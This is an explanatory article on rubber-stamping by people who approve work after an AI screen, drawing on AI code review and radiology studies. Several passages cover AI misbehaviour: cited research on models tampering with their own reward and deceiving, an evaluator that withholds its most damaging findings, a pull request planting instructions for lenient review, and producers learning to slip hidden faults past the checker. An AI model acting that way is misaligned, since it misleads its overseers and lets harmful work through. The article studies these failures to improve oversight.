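# Rubber-stamping by people who approve AI-screened work

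## How AI screening followed by human approval works

Rubber-stamping means approving something without an examination that could have led to a different decision. Offices and committees have always done it, and a newer form appears in organisations that use artificial intelligence to screen work. An AI system reads each piece of work first and either sends it back or passes it to a person, who must sign it before it takes effect. Officially, the person is a second, separate check. But someone who only receives work that has passed a screening may come to rely on the screening and treat their own signature as a formality.

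The AI evaluator is the system that examines the work. It can flag or reject work, but it can't give final approval. The approver is the person whose signature the work needs. A passed item is a piece of work that the evaluator examined and did not flag, and silence is the absence of any flag or objection on that item.

### From a proposed change to a merged one

Software is a good place to see this arrangement because it's common there and the companies that offer AI reviewers publish detailed manuals for them. GitHub, the site where many software teams keep their code, reports in *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* that its own AI assistant, Copilot, accounts for more than one in five code reviews on the site.

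Suppose a developer at an online shop rewrites the code that pays out refunds, and the new version pays a customer twice if they click the button twice. The developer opens a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes that other people can read and comment on before the changes are merged, or added to the main copy of the program.

Next, the developer or an automatic rule requests a review from the AI evaluator. Copilot usually returns one in less than 30 seconds, according to GitHub. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, offers a reviewer that takes 20 minutes on average. Its several AI agents read the change in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem, and a verification step filters out false alarms before any comment reaches the developer.

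If the tool catches the double refund, it leaves a comment on the line, often with a suggested repair. The developer fixes the code or dismisses the comment. If the tool leaves no comment, the change moves on to a colleague. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes a rule that lets a team require a set number of approving reviews before a merge, either from people with permission to edit the code or from a designated owner of that part of it. The colleague presses Approve, with or without reading the change. Once somebody merges it, the shop's refunds run on the new code.

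The AI evaluator in these tools usually flags problems rather than rejecting the code. By default, Copilot leaves a "Comment" review, which neither approves nor formally requests changes. Findings from Anthropic's tool don't block a merge either, though a team can set up its own software to refuse the merge based on the count of serious findings. Anthropic advises technical leads to keep a code owner's approval as a separate requirement. The UK's Ministry of Justice similarly tells its developers that Copilot's comments are advisory and don't replace the existing approval process.

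A team can also remove the human approval step. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announces an option, off by default, that counts Copilot's approval toward the required number just as a teammate's would. A project that requires one approval and turns this on no longer needs a human approver for the files the option covers.

### Why a person keeps the last word

The most obvious reason for human approval is that the AI evaluator makes mistakes. GitHub warns that Copilot may miss problems in a pull request and tells users to add a human review. Some misses are predictable because the fault depends on information the tool doesn't have. The double refund, for example, might be hard to spot in the new code but obvious to a colleague who remembers that the shop's old button blocked second clicks. Copilot now reads linked discussions as well as code, which helps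 it with changes that look reasonable alone but don't fit the project's requirements, though it still can't read what nobody wrote down.

A harder worry is misalignment, when a system's behaviour serves a goal other than the one its users intend. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) cites experiments in which language models tampered with their own reward, and others that suggest strategic deception under controlled pressure. It concludes only that good behaviour under one kind of supervision may not carry over to another with different tools or incentives. An AI evaluator that did well in testing could therefore still let bad work through in use.

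A milder version of this needs no deception. GitHub and Anthropic use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on comments to improve their AI reviewers. People can give a thumbs-down to a comment that annoys them, but when the reviewer misses a fault, there is no comment to rate. GitHub also tests Copilot against known code faults, which does measure misses, but the everyday ratings probably favour fewer and safer comments.

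The work under review can even influence the AI reviewer. Copilot takes its project-specific instructions from the branch that contains the proposed changes, which lets developers try out new instructions before merging them. A pull request could therefore, in principle, include instructions to review it leniently. As a general rule, Kasneci and Kasneci advise letting a model propose actions but having something outside the model authorise them.

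Someone also has to answer for the result. If the shop pays out thousands of double refunds, its managers will want a person who can explain why the change was made, and nobody can discipline software. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies on accountability for applications of large language models and found the human role badly under-described. Writers mention oversight without saying who reviews the work, what evidence that person sees, or whether they may overrule the machine. A name on an approval shows who signed, but not whether the signer saw the evidence or could have refused.

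### What the absence of a comment can mean

Suppose Copilot left no comment on the refund change. It may have checked for this kind of fault and correctly found none, or it may have checked and missed one. The colleague would like to assume the first.

But the tool may never have checked the code for this fault, for any of many reasons described in the manuals. Copilot skips log files, SVG images and files that list the outside packages a program depends on. Until late August 2026, when GitHub (2026) changed this, it also skipped very large pull requests and some written by bots. Administrators can exclude chosen folders, using controls that GitHub (2026) added in June. By default, Anthropic's tool looks for bugs that would break a running program and does not flag missing tests, and teams can add their own rules about what to skip.

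By default, Copilot does not review a pull request again when the developer adds changes. If a last-minute cleanup introduced the double refund, Copilot's clean review applies to an earlier version of the code.

The tool may instead have had some indication of a fault, but not enough to cross its threshold for a comment. Every such tool needs a threshold, because commenting on everything would bury the useful comments. The threshold can depend on how confident the system is and how serious the fault would be. Anthropic suggests that for less important folders a team might instruct its tool to "only report if near-certain and severe". OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub* describes a reviewer that posts only issues graded P0 or P1, the labels for high-priority risks. A double refund that the system graded as likely but minor, or as grave but doubtful, could fall below either threshold.

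Settings also affect which findings an AI reviewer reports. At the lowest effort level, the version of Anthropic's reviewer that runs on a developer's own machine reports only its highest-confidence findings, and higher levels cover more. For the same code, an empty result is therefore weaker evidence that there are no problems at the lowest level than at a high one.

GitHub reports that Copilot leaves no comment in 29% of its reviews, and defends this restraint with the motto "Silence is better than noise". That 29% includes both sound changes and changes with faults that Copilot missed or withheld. Copilot can also leave faults unmentioned in the reviews where it does comment. It averages about five comments per review, and an approver who sees all five resolved may feel that the change has been thoroughly checked, even if the double refund is in a part of the code that Copilot didn't comment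 on.

These differences affect what the approver should do next. If the tool didn't check for the fault, the approver has to do all the checking for it. If the tool detected a possible fault but didn't report it, the approver would do best to look at the line where it found one, but an empty comment box doesn't show which line that is.

### How the interface merges these meanings

An empty comment box looks the same in all these cases, and the symbols next to it can add to the confusion. GitHub shows the results of automatic checks alongside a pull request, typically with a green tick for a pass, and a team can make some checks a condition of merging. According to GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks*, a required check counts as successful if its conclusion is "success", "neutral" or "skipped". A job skipped because of a condition in the project's configuration reports "Success",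 according to GitHub's *Status checks*. So a test for duplicate payments that never ran can look like one that ran and found nothing. But if a filter skips an entire workflow (a group of jobs), its checks stay pending and block the merge.

Anthropic's reviewer always ends with the conclusion "neutral" so that it never blocks a merge. The conclusion is the same whether the review was clean, had serious findings, crashed, or ran out of time. The titles differ ("Code review failed", for example), so an approver can tell a crash from a clean result by reading the title, but not from the conclusion alone.

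A change that the tool never opened has not passed screening, but the approver may have no easy way of knowing that.

Copilot's reviews now also include an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. This distinguishes a finished review from one that never took place, but it is a single verdict on the whole change. The approver still has to find out which files and which kinds of fault the tool did not cover. "Ready to approve" is also much closer to an endorsement than an empty box is.

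### Names for what can go wrong

Much of the vocabulary comes from research on pilots and other operators of automated equipment. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA on computerised decision aids, distinguished two kinds of mistake. An omission error is a failure to notice or act on a problem because the machine didn't flag it. The colleague makes this error by approving the double refund because Copilot left no comment on it. A commission error happens when a person follows a machine's instruction or warning without checking it, or in spite of other evidence, such as when the developer deletes a correct safeguard that Copilot wrongly flagged as redundant. Approving faulty code because of a "ready to approve" verdict is a bit of both, since the approver misses a fault and also follows a recommendation.

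Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant, as when the colleague stops opening the refund files after months of clean reviews. Automation bias means giving a machine's output too much weight relative to other available evidence, as when the colleague trusts Copilot's clean review over a failed test for double clicks.

Researchers distinguish automation bias from complacency in different ways. Skitka treats both omission and commission errors as products of automation bias. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, connect incorrect advice with automation bias and missing advice with complacency. By that division, reading too much into the absence of a flag from an evaluator would be mainly a complacency problem. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias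 in human use of automation*, noted that researchers had typically studied the two separately, and proposed one model to explain both.

Sensitivity is the share of defective items that a checker catches. If 50 of 1,000 changes are faulty and the tool flags 40 of those, its sensitivity is 80%. Approvers have a sensitivity too, and the one that matters is the share they catch of the ten faulty changes the tool missed. An override is a human decision that departs from what the evaluator's output suggests, such as the colleague's refusal to merge the refund change despite the empty comment box.

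As defined at the start, an approval is a rubber stamp if the colleague would have pressed Approve whatever the file contained, even if the code is perfect. A colleague who opens the refund code, follows a payment through it and misses the fault has still given a real approval.

This is why a high approval rate doesn't prove that an approver is rubber-stamping. If the AI passes 960 changes and ten are faulty, an approver who catches all ten still approves about 99%, compared with 100% for one who never looks. Kasneci and Kasneci make the same point: if people approve most outputs unchanged, the model may be very good or the review may be a formality. They use the phrase "fictional human oversight" for supervision in which the reviewer can't in practice judge independently because they lack time, expertise, evidence or authority. This covers more than laziness. It includes, for example, a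 colleague who reads every line of the refund code but has no power to stop the release. Their paper is a perspective piece and doesn't estimate how common such supervision is.

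## What an AI evaluator's silence is worth as evidence

A passed item is usually less likely to be defective than an unexamined one. How much less depends on three numbers: the share of all items that are defective (p), the evaluator's sensitivity (s), and its false-flag rate (f), which is the share of sound items that it flags by mistake. Together they give the residual defect rate, the share of passed items that are defective anyway:

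residual defect rate = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The top of the fraction is the defective work that gets through, and the bottom is all the work that gets through.

In the earlier case of 1,000 items, an evaluator with a sensitivity of 80% misses 10 of the 50 defective ones. If it also wrongly flags 10% of the 950 sound items, it stops 95 of them and lets 855 through. The approver then receives 865 items, 10 of them defective, so the defect rate has dropped from 5% to 1.16%.

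That is a real improvement, but it depends heavily on some of the inputs and hardly at all on others:

| What changes | Passed items | Defective among them | Residual defect rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 865 | 10 | 1.16% |
| No false flags | 960 | 10 | 1.04% |
| False flags on 30% of sound items | 675 | 10 | 1.48% |
| Sensitivity of 50% | 880 | 25 | 2.84% |
| 200 defective items instead of 50 | 760 | 40 | 5.26% |
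| Sensitivity of 10%, equal to the false-flag rate | 900 | 45 | 5.00% |

False flags waste people's time but barely affect what silence is worth as evidence. Sensitivity matters much more. If the evaluator flags sound and defective items at the same rate, its silence is no evidence that an item is sound, even though it still sends back 100 items and appears to be working. The starting defect rate matters too. Screened work from a team with 200 defects is slightly riskier than unscreened work from a team with 50, so an approver who knows only that the tool "catches 80%" can't work out how likely an unflagged item is to be defective.

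The 80% detection rate in the example may be too high. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts and had language models review them. One pairing of two reviews found 43% of the errors and another found 57%. If the evaluator in the example caught 57% of defects, about 22 defects would reach the approver and the residual rate would be about 2.5%. However, planted errors may be harder or easier to find than natural ones, and newer models may do better.

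### What the approver adds

If the evaluator misses ten defects, an approver who catches 70% of them leaves three, one who catches 40% leaves six, and one who signs without reading leaves all ten.

Those percentages apply only to the ten missed defects. A person who catches 70% of the defects in unscreened work might catch only 40% of these, because the ten aren't a random sample of the original 50. The evaluator missed all ten, and a person may miss them for the same reasons.

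Suppose 30 of the 50 defects are plain and 20 are subtle, and the evaluator misses one plain defect and nine subtle ones. On unscreened work, the approver would catch 94% of the plain defects and 34% of the subtle ones, or 35 of the 50 (70%). But nine of the ten defects that reach the approver are subtle, so an approver who reads every item as carefully as before catches only four of the ten on average (40%).

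Software engineers ran into the same problem in the 1980s, when they hoped to make critical systems safer by having separate teams write the same program. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of a program on a million cases. The versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated. Even so, groups of three versions that went by majority vote were, on average, about ten times as reliable as single versions.

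Eckhardt and Lee had explained in 1985 why this should happen. Some inputs are hard for everyone. When one program fails, that is a sign that the input was hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too, even if the two teams never speak to each other. Littlewood and colleagues give a toy example with five inputs, in which a randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If two such programs failed independently, both would fail about 0.003% of the time. Instead, both fail 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often.

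Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended this model to programs that come from different methods. Their version suits an evaluator and an approver better, since a person and a language model won't find all the same things hard. For a randomly chosen defect, it gives:

P(both miss it) = P(evaluator misses it) × P(approver misses it) + covariance

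The covariance measures how far the same defects are hard for both the evaluator and the approver to catch. In the example, the evaluator misses 20% of defects and the approver, working alone, misses 30%. If their misses were independent, both would miss 6% of defects, or three out of 50. The covariance, which arises because some defects are plain and others subtle, adds another 6%, so six defects get through.

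This also changes which improvements to the evaluator are worth making. Catching the one plain defect it missed would change almost nothing, because the approver would probably have caught that defect anyway, whereas catching one more subtle defect would do eleven times as much good.

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, applied the covariance formula to a person who reads breast X-rays with the help of a program that marks suspicious areas. They doubted that the formula would hold in practice, because it assumes that the program's output doesn't change how the person searches. Their more general model instead uses the person's failure rate when the machine has failed. For the approver, that rate is 30%, 60% or 100% in the three cases above. It can rise because the same items are hard for both the person and the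 machine, or because people read differently when they see no flag. Researchers have studied the second effect in separate experiments.

Evidence from computer-aided cancer detection suggests that cases that are hard for people can also be hard for the program assisting them. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, in *Computer Aided Detection*, reanalysed a study in which 50 experienced readers examined 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, with and without a detection program. The program tended to mark the cancers that readers would have found anyway and mishandled most of those they would have missed. It was an image-analysis tool from the early 2000s, so the size of the effect may not carry over to language models that read code or documents.

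The covariance can also be negative, in which case the pair does better than the hopeful figure. That could happen when the approver knows things the evaluator can't know, like the colleague who remembers the shop's old refund button. Littlewood and colleagues mention one experiment with a negative covariance but call it rather contrived, and they conclude that engineers have to measure dependence instead of assuming a value for it. For an approver, this means measuring what they catch specifically among the items the evaluator passed.

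### Faults the evaluator can't see

An overall sensitivity of 80% can hide large differences between kinds of fault. Suppose 45 of the 50 defects are ordinary and the evaluator catches 40 of them. The other five are of a kind that it never catches, such as conflicts with a requirement that nobody wrote down. It still catches 40 out of 50, but its silence now means something different for each kind:

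| Kind of defect | Before screening | Among passed items |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 in 1,000 (4.5%) | 5 in 865 (0.58%) |
| Never caught | 5 in 1,000 (0.5%) | 5 in 865 (0.58%) |

An AI evaluator's silence is strong evidence against ordinary defects, whose rate among unflagged items is about an eighth of the rate before screening. It gives no reassurance about unwritten requirements. The evaluator removed 135 other items but none that violated those requirements, so the rate of violations is slightly higher among the items that remain.

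Screening has also shifted the mix of defects. The kind that the evaluator never catches made up a tenth of all defects before screening and makes up half afterwards. An approver with ten spare minutes would do better to ask whether the change fits the business than to reread for slips that the evaluator is good at finding.

Some of these blind spots arise because the evaluator lacks information, and a more capable model doesn't necessarily remove them. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compares language models that judge work with and without the source document. It measures balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad cases and the share of good cases that a judge identifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. Without the document, the three tiers of model scored 0.575, 0.565 and 0.587. With it, even the worst scored 0.775. So if an evaluator never received the contract that a summary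 describes, its silence is almost worthless as evidence that the summary matches the contract, and a better model would hardly change that.

### When one language model checks another

Language models increasingly produce the work under review as well as evaluate it. If the producer and evaluator make the same mistakes, the evaluator will tend to pass the producer's errors. For example, suppose an evaluator checks the answer to a factual question by working out its own answer and objecting if the two differ. It will pass a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake.

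In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer. They compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the second, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, as did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

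The researchers then used some of the models as judges of the others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it shared the mistake. For an approver, this means that an evaluator's sensitivity depends on which model's work it is checking, and can be 80% for one model and well below that for another.

Raw agreement between models can mislead, since two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree often even if their errors have nothing to do with each other. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore designed a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

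similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of zero means that two models agree as much as unrelated models of the same accuracy would. Giving the same wrong answer raises the score, but two different wrong answers don't count as agreement. The team sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared each model with those in its group from other developers, and found that similarity rose with accuracy.

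They also had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 others, without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, one Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although on the multiple-choice version the Llama model scored 51% and the Qwen model 41%. The study shows only a correlation, and it measures similarity on multiple-choice questions, which are quite different from reviewing a pull request. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that better models will also be more independent checkers.

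Trusting an item only when several evaluators are all silent gives less protection if they tend to miss the same defects. Two evaluators that each miss 20% of defects would both miss two of the 50 if their misses were unrelated, but between three and four if their misses had a correlation of 0.21. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that average correlation between the errors of ten language-model judges. They calculate that the ten judges carry about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

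Even that may be too hopeful for the hardest items. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 leading models were all wrong on about 3% of questions in two test sets. A standard statistical model based on the correlation between pairs predicted 0.1% on one set and 0.5% on the other. Every model seems to fail on a small group of questions, like the five defects the evaluator in the example never catches, and adding more evaluators doesn't help with those. Using a different type of AI may not help much either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, a different type of judge.

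There is also some evidence that different models make different errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compares three leading models as checkers of longer tasks and finds that their errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. This suggests that one model may catch what another misses, but the errors include false alarms as well as misses, and only shared misses make the models' silence weaker evidence that the work is sound. Some of the difference may simply reflect how strict each model is. On the coding tasks, GPT-5.4 was strict and often invented requirements, while the other two were more permissive and sometimes overlooked missing steps. A low overlap can also still be more than chance would produce, since two judges that each err independently on a tenth of items would share only about 5% of the errors that either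 one makes.

Song's experiment measured misses directly. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 43% of the planted errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 57%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the benefit may come from using a more capable reviewer rather than a different one. Song's own audit also found no raw model output for the same-model reviews and led to the exclusion of one run of doubtful origin. A second model probably helps, but there is little basis for estimating the pair's miss rate by multiplying the two models' individual rates.

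### Withheld objections and producers that adapt

The example so far assumes that the evaluator reports every defect it detects. If it doesn't, its sensitivity for the approver's purposes is the share of defects it reports. Suppose the evaluator still detects 40 defects but does not report five of them. Fifteen defects now reach the approver, and the residual rate rises from 1.16% to 1.72%.

The formula counts every defect equally, so the small change in the rate doesn't show how much harm the extra five defects would do. A reporting threshold will mostly suppress minor or doubtful findings, so those five may do little harm. But a misaligned evaluator could produce the same 1.72% rate by staying silent on the five most damaging defects.

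If an approver has reason to think that an evaluator would not flag a certain kind of fault, its silence is no evidence that such faults are absent, however well it scored in tests. Silence can even be evidence of a defect. If 5% of items were defective and an evaluator flagged 10% of the sound items but only 4% of the defective ones, 5.3% of the items it passed would be defective.

The producer can also weaken the evidence, even if the evaluator stays the same. Producers usually revise flagged work and resubmit it. If the producer repairs all 40 flagged defects and every item then passes, 10 of the 1,000 items are still defective, or 1%. If the producer repairs only 20 and rewrites the other 20 just enough to avoid another flag, 30 defective items pass, or 3%. In both cases, the approver sees a clean result on every item.

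Over time, a producer that gets this feedback may learn which faults the evaluator overlooks, even without intending to deceive. A person can pick up habits that avoid comments, and an AI system trained to get work past the evaluator is rewarded for work with a hidden fault just as it is for sound work.

Suppose the producer still makes 50 defects per 1,000 items, but now only nine are ordinary and 41 are a kind the evaluator never catches. The evaluator still catches eight of the nine ordinary defects, the same rate as before, but its overall sensitivity falls from 80% to 16%. The approver receives 897 unflagged items, of which 42 (4.7%) are defective, barely better than the 5% without screening. The number of flagged items falls from 135 to 103, and a manager who tracks that number could easily conclude that the work has improved.

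## What reviewers miss when the machine flags nothing

Approvers are left with the harder defects, and they may also read differently when they know that a machine has flagged nothing. Counting the defects that both the person and the machine missed doesn't separate these two effects. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, for example, people read mammograms (breast X-rays) that an AI had already read. They missed 45 cancers in 1,760 readings, and the AI had also missed 32 of those 45. The 32 may have been hard to see, or the readers might have found some of them if the AI's result hadn't reassured them.

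Researchers isolate the effect of a missing flag by giving people the same items with and without the machine's output, then looking at the items the machine missed. Most of the experiments below come from radiology, where biopsies and later scans show who had cancer.

### The same cancers with and without marks

The trial mentioned earlier, in which 50 readers examined 180 cases, found no significant effect of the detection program on average. But it included only about 16 cancers that the program had missed. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, therefore assembled 60 cases with more of the program's failures. Of the 30 cancers in this set, the program had marked 10 correctly, 11 only in the wrong places, and 9 not at all.

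Twenty readers from UK screening centres decided whether to recall each woman for more tests. All had used the program in the earlier trial, and nobody told them it did much worse on this set. They recalled only 52% of the cancers, compared with 76% when readers used the program in that trial.

That result alone proves little, since the researchers had picked cases that might be hard for anyone. So they showed the same images without the program's marks to 19 other readers, who recalled 68% of the cancers. The gap was widest where the program had marked nothing:

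| Type of case | Recalled by readers who saw no marks | Recalled by readers who saw the program's marks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked correctly (10) | 90% | 81% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong places (11) | 66% | 53% |
| Cancer, not marked (9) | 46% | 21% |
| Healthy, not marked (18) | 12% | 6% |

Marks in the wrong places also seem to have done some harm. This is a little like an AI reviewer commenting on several lines of a pull request but not on the faulty one.

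In the last row, readers who saw the program's output recalled about half as many of the unmarked cases, whether or not the woman had cancer. They may have become less willing to recall an unmarked case without becoming much worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue. An approver who changed in the same way would send back fewer sound changes and let more faulty ones through.

The main weakness is that the researchers didn't assign readers to the two groups at random. They planned the second study only after seeing the first one's surprising results. The group with marks also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers, where the program should have helped. That difference was not statistically significant, but it suggests that some of the 25-point gap on unmarked cancers may come from differences between the readers rather than from the marks.

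The researchers also concluded that six of the 30 cancers probably couldn't be seen on a mammogram, after six experienced readers looked at the images again knowing where each cancer was. Without those six cancers, readers recalled 54% of the unmarked cancers when they saw no marks and 33% when they saw the program's output. The gap is still large, but it is based on only five cancers.

The readers had some reason to find the absence of marks reassuring. In each set of 60 cases from the earlier trial, only one or two of the unmarked cases were cancers, and six to 11 were healthy. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers. Many readers apparently didn't notice the change. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the program had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful because there seemed to be fewer distracting ones.

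Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, avoided comparing unlike groups by going back to the earlier trial, where the same people had read each case both with and without the program's marks. They entered 2,889 paper reports into a database to see which spots each reader had noted. After leaving out the cancers that every reader had recalled, they had 82 visible signs of cancer, of which the program had correctly marked 48.

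When readers could see the program's output, they rated the correctly marked signs as suspicious 2.0 percentage points more often, and the others 3.7 points less often. Across all 82 signs, the rate fell by 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. The trial's average had hidden two real, opposite effects. With effects of the same size, the program would have needed to mark about 65% of the signs, instead of 59%, for the gains to balance the losses.

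This matters for anyone who judges an approval process by its overall results. An organisation could find that its approvers do equally well with and without an AI evaluator, even though they have got worse at catching the defects the AI misses.

The reanalysis found a much smaller effect than the 2004 experiment, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because one counts signs of cancer and the other counts whole cases. The reanalysis is better evidence that the effect is real, because it compared readers with themselves. The 2004 figures come from unusual cases and two different groups, so they probably overstate the effect's normal size. But the reanalysis is exploratory, depends on one expert's judgement of where the cancers were, and covers a single program.

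It also found that about 13.5% of the recalls of women with cancer were for the wrong spot. The share was practically the same with and without marks, so these errors don't explain the effect of the program. But they show that a checker can make the correct decision without noticing the real problem. For example, a colleague who rejects the refund change because of a badly named variable stops the double refund without finding it.

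### A wrong "normal" and a wrong alarm

When a program leaves a mammogram unmarked, the reader has to infer that it found nothing. Other systems give an explicit verdict, which is closer to Copilot's "ready to approve". Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested such verdicts with six radiologists, who read the same 90 chest X-rays, half of them showing lung cancer, in four sessions at least a month apart.

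The radiologists had no AI result in the first session. In the other three, each image was labelled "Normal" or "Abnormal", and the experimenter also read the result aloud. The researchers had chosen these results themselves, without using an AI, and made 12 of them wrong, including four cancers labelled "Normal". They excluded one radiologist from the analysis for doubting the cover story.

Without an AI result, the other five missed an estimated 2.7% of those four cancers. When the label was "Normal", they missed 33.0% if they believed the result would stay in the patient's file and 26.7% if they believed it would be deleted.

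The paper concludes that deleting the AI result reduces the harm, but for missed cancers the difference could well be chance (p = 0.13). The evidence is better for false alarms. For eight healthy patients wrongly labelled "Abnormal", the radiologists asked for an unnecessary follow-up scan 86.0% of the time if the result stayed on file and 80.5% if it didn't (p = 0.03). That difference is still small, as both rates are far above the 51.4% without any AI result.

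Five radiologists reading four cancers make only 20 decisions per session, so the 33% miss rate is about six or seven misses. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 21.5% to 46.9%. The session without AI also always came first, but any benefit from practice should have reduced misses in the later sessions, so the order probably doesn't explain such a large increase.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, *Radiology*, July 2026) used a commercial AI system and its real mistakes. Ten readers from the UK's national breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided and then again with the AI six weeks later. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. A typical reader went from catching ten of them to five or six. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*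 gives a p value of 0.002 for this fall.

False alarms had no such effect. The AI marked something as suspicious in 14 healthy cases, and readers correctly cleared 21% of these alone and 39% with the AI. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, takes this as a sign that radiologists handle false alarms well. That seems generous, since even with the AI a typical reader recalled eight or nine of the 14 healthy women.

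It is also odd that false marks from the AI made readers less likely to flag a healthy case. The way the system presented its findings might explain this. It scored each suspicious region out of 100 and displayed those that scored at least 10. AuntMinnie describes one healthy case with two marks scored at 35 and one at 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something in it when they worked alone, but only two did so with the AI. A low score may have reassured readers who were already worried about a spot, much as the absence of a mark would have.

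The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment, who saw only the word "Abnormal", did the opposite and raised many more false alarms. In the older mammography trial, wrong marks also made readers somewhat more likely to call a healthy spot suspicious. So we can't assume that people are generally good at dismissing wrong flags. The evidence on missing flags is more consistent, since people missed more cancers in all of these comparisons.

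A general change in readers between rounds could also explain the results of Taib and colleagues. Every reader did the unaided round first, and if they had all become more reluctant to recall women by the second, they would have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy cases. Hall reports that readers' eye movements changed only where the AI was wrong, which counts somewhat against this explanation. But readers can become more reluctant to recall women without looking at the images differently. The study also used only one company's software, and its readers had little experience of working with AI.

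### Looking without noticing

Eye-tracking data from Taib and colleagues give only slight support to the idea that people miss more because they search less. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers' eyes paused 0.44 times per second with the AI and 0.47 times without it. The median reading time for a case with no marks was 25 seconds, so the difference comes to less than one pause. It's hard to see how that alone could make a typical reader miss four or five more cancers out of 14.

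Where people look may matter more. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, a study led by Jessie Gommers, radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, and were more accurate on average with AI support. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that they also spent more time on the areas the AI flagged and less on the rest of the breast. This is efficient when the AI flags the right areas, but any cancer it misses is in the part of the image that now gets less attention.

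But people can also look at the right place and fail to notice what is there. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), students inspected 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked components and bad soldering. Each image was blurred except inside a small square that the student moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board the student uncovered and for how long.

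Some participants worked alone. The others received boards that a robot had supposedly inspected first, with red marks around the defects it had found. (The inspection was staged, and the researchers had placed the marks.) They had to find any defects the robot had missed and remove any wrong marks. For the first 240 images, the robot marked every defect. In the last 80, it missed five of the 24 defects.

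The final analysis covered 42 people. Those who worked alone found an average of 4.2 of the five defects, and those who followed the robot found 3.3. Yet both groups uncovered around 90% of the boards' surface and spent about the same time on each image, starting at around 19 seconds and falling to around 11 as they got used to the task. Afterwards, both groups reported similar effort, performance and feelings of responsibility.

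Cymek and colleagues suggest that the people who followed the robot kept moving the mouse over the boards but paid less attention to what it uncovered. They compare this with earlier studies in which pilots looked at a cockpit display without noticing that it showed the wrong mode. The experiment didn't measure attention, so the researchers infer that it dropped because the people who followed the robot found fewer defects than the other group, despite looking at the boards for just as long.

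The evidence for the difference is fairly thin, with only five defects and a small sample. The reported p value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, which checks only whether people do worse after a robot. A two-sided test would give about 0.07, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. A one-sided test is defensible here because the researchers predicted the direction and registered the study in advance, but the result needs repeating with more people.

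The evidence that both groups searched equally hard is also limited. The statistical comparison of the area uncovered leaves out the last 80 images, which contain the missed defects. The averages for those images look similar too, but with so few people, a modest difference in effort could have gone undetected.

If the finding holds up, the most convenient ways of monitoring approvers may not reveal poor checking. A software team might record how long a colleague keeps the refund code open and whether they scroll to the end. Similar measures barely differed between people who followed the robot and people who worked alone, even though those who followed the robot found almost one fewer defect out of five. Asking them how carefully they had checked wouldn't have helped either.

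### What the extra misses do to the final result

In the example of 1,000 items, the evaluator misses ten defects, and an approver who reads as carefully as ever catches four of them. The experiments give a rough idea of what happens if silence makes that approver less likely to notice. The last column assumes that the approver's catch falls in the same proportion as it did in each experiment:

| Experiment | Found without the machine's output | Found when the machine had missed it | Missed defects the approver would catch, out of ten |
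|---|---|---|---|
| No effect of silence | – | – | 4.0 |
| Cymek and colleagues | 85% | 66% | 3.1 |
| Bernstein and colleagues, result kept on file | 97% | 67% | 2.8 |
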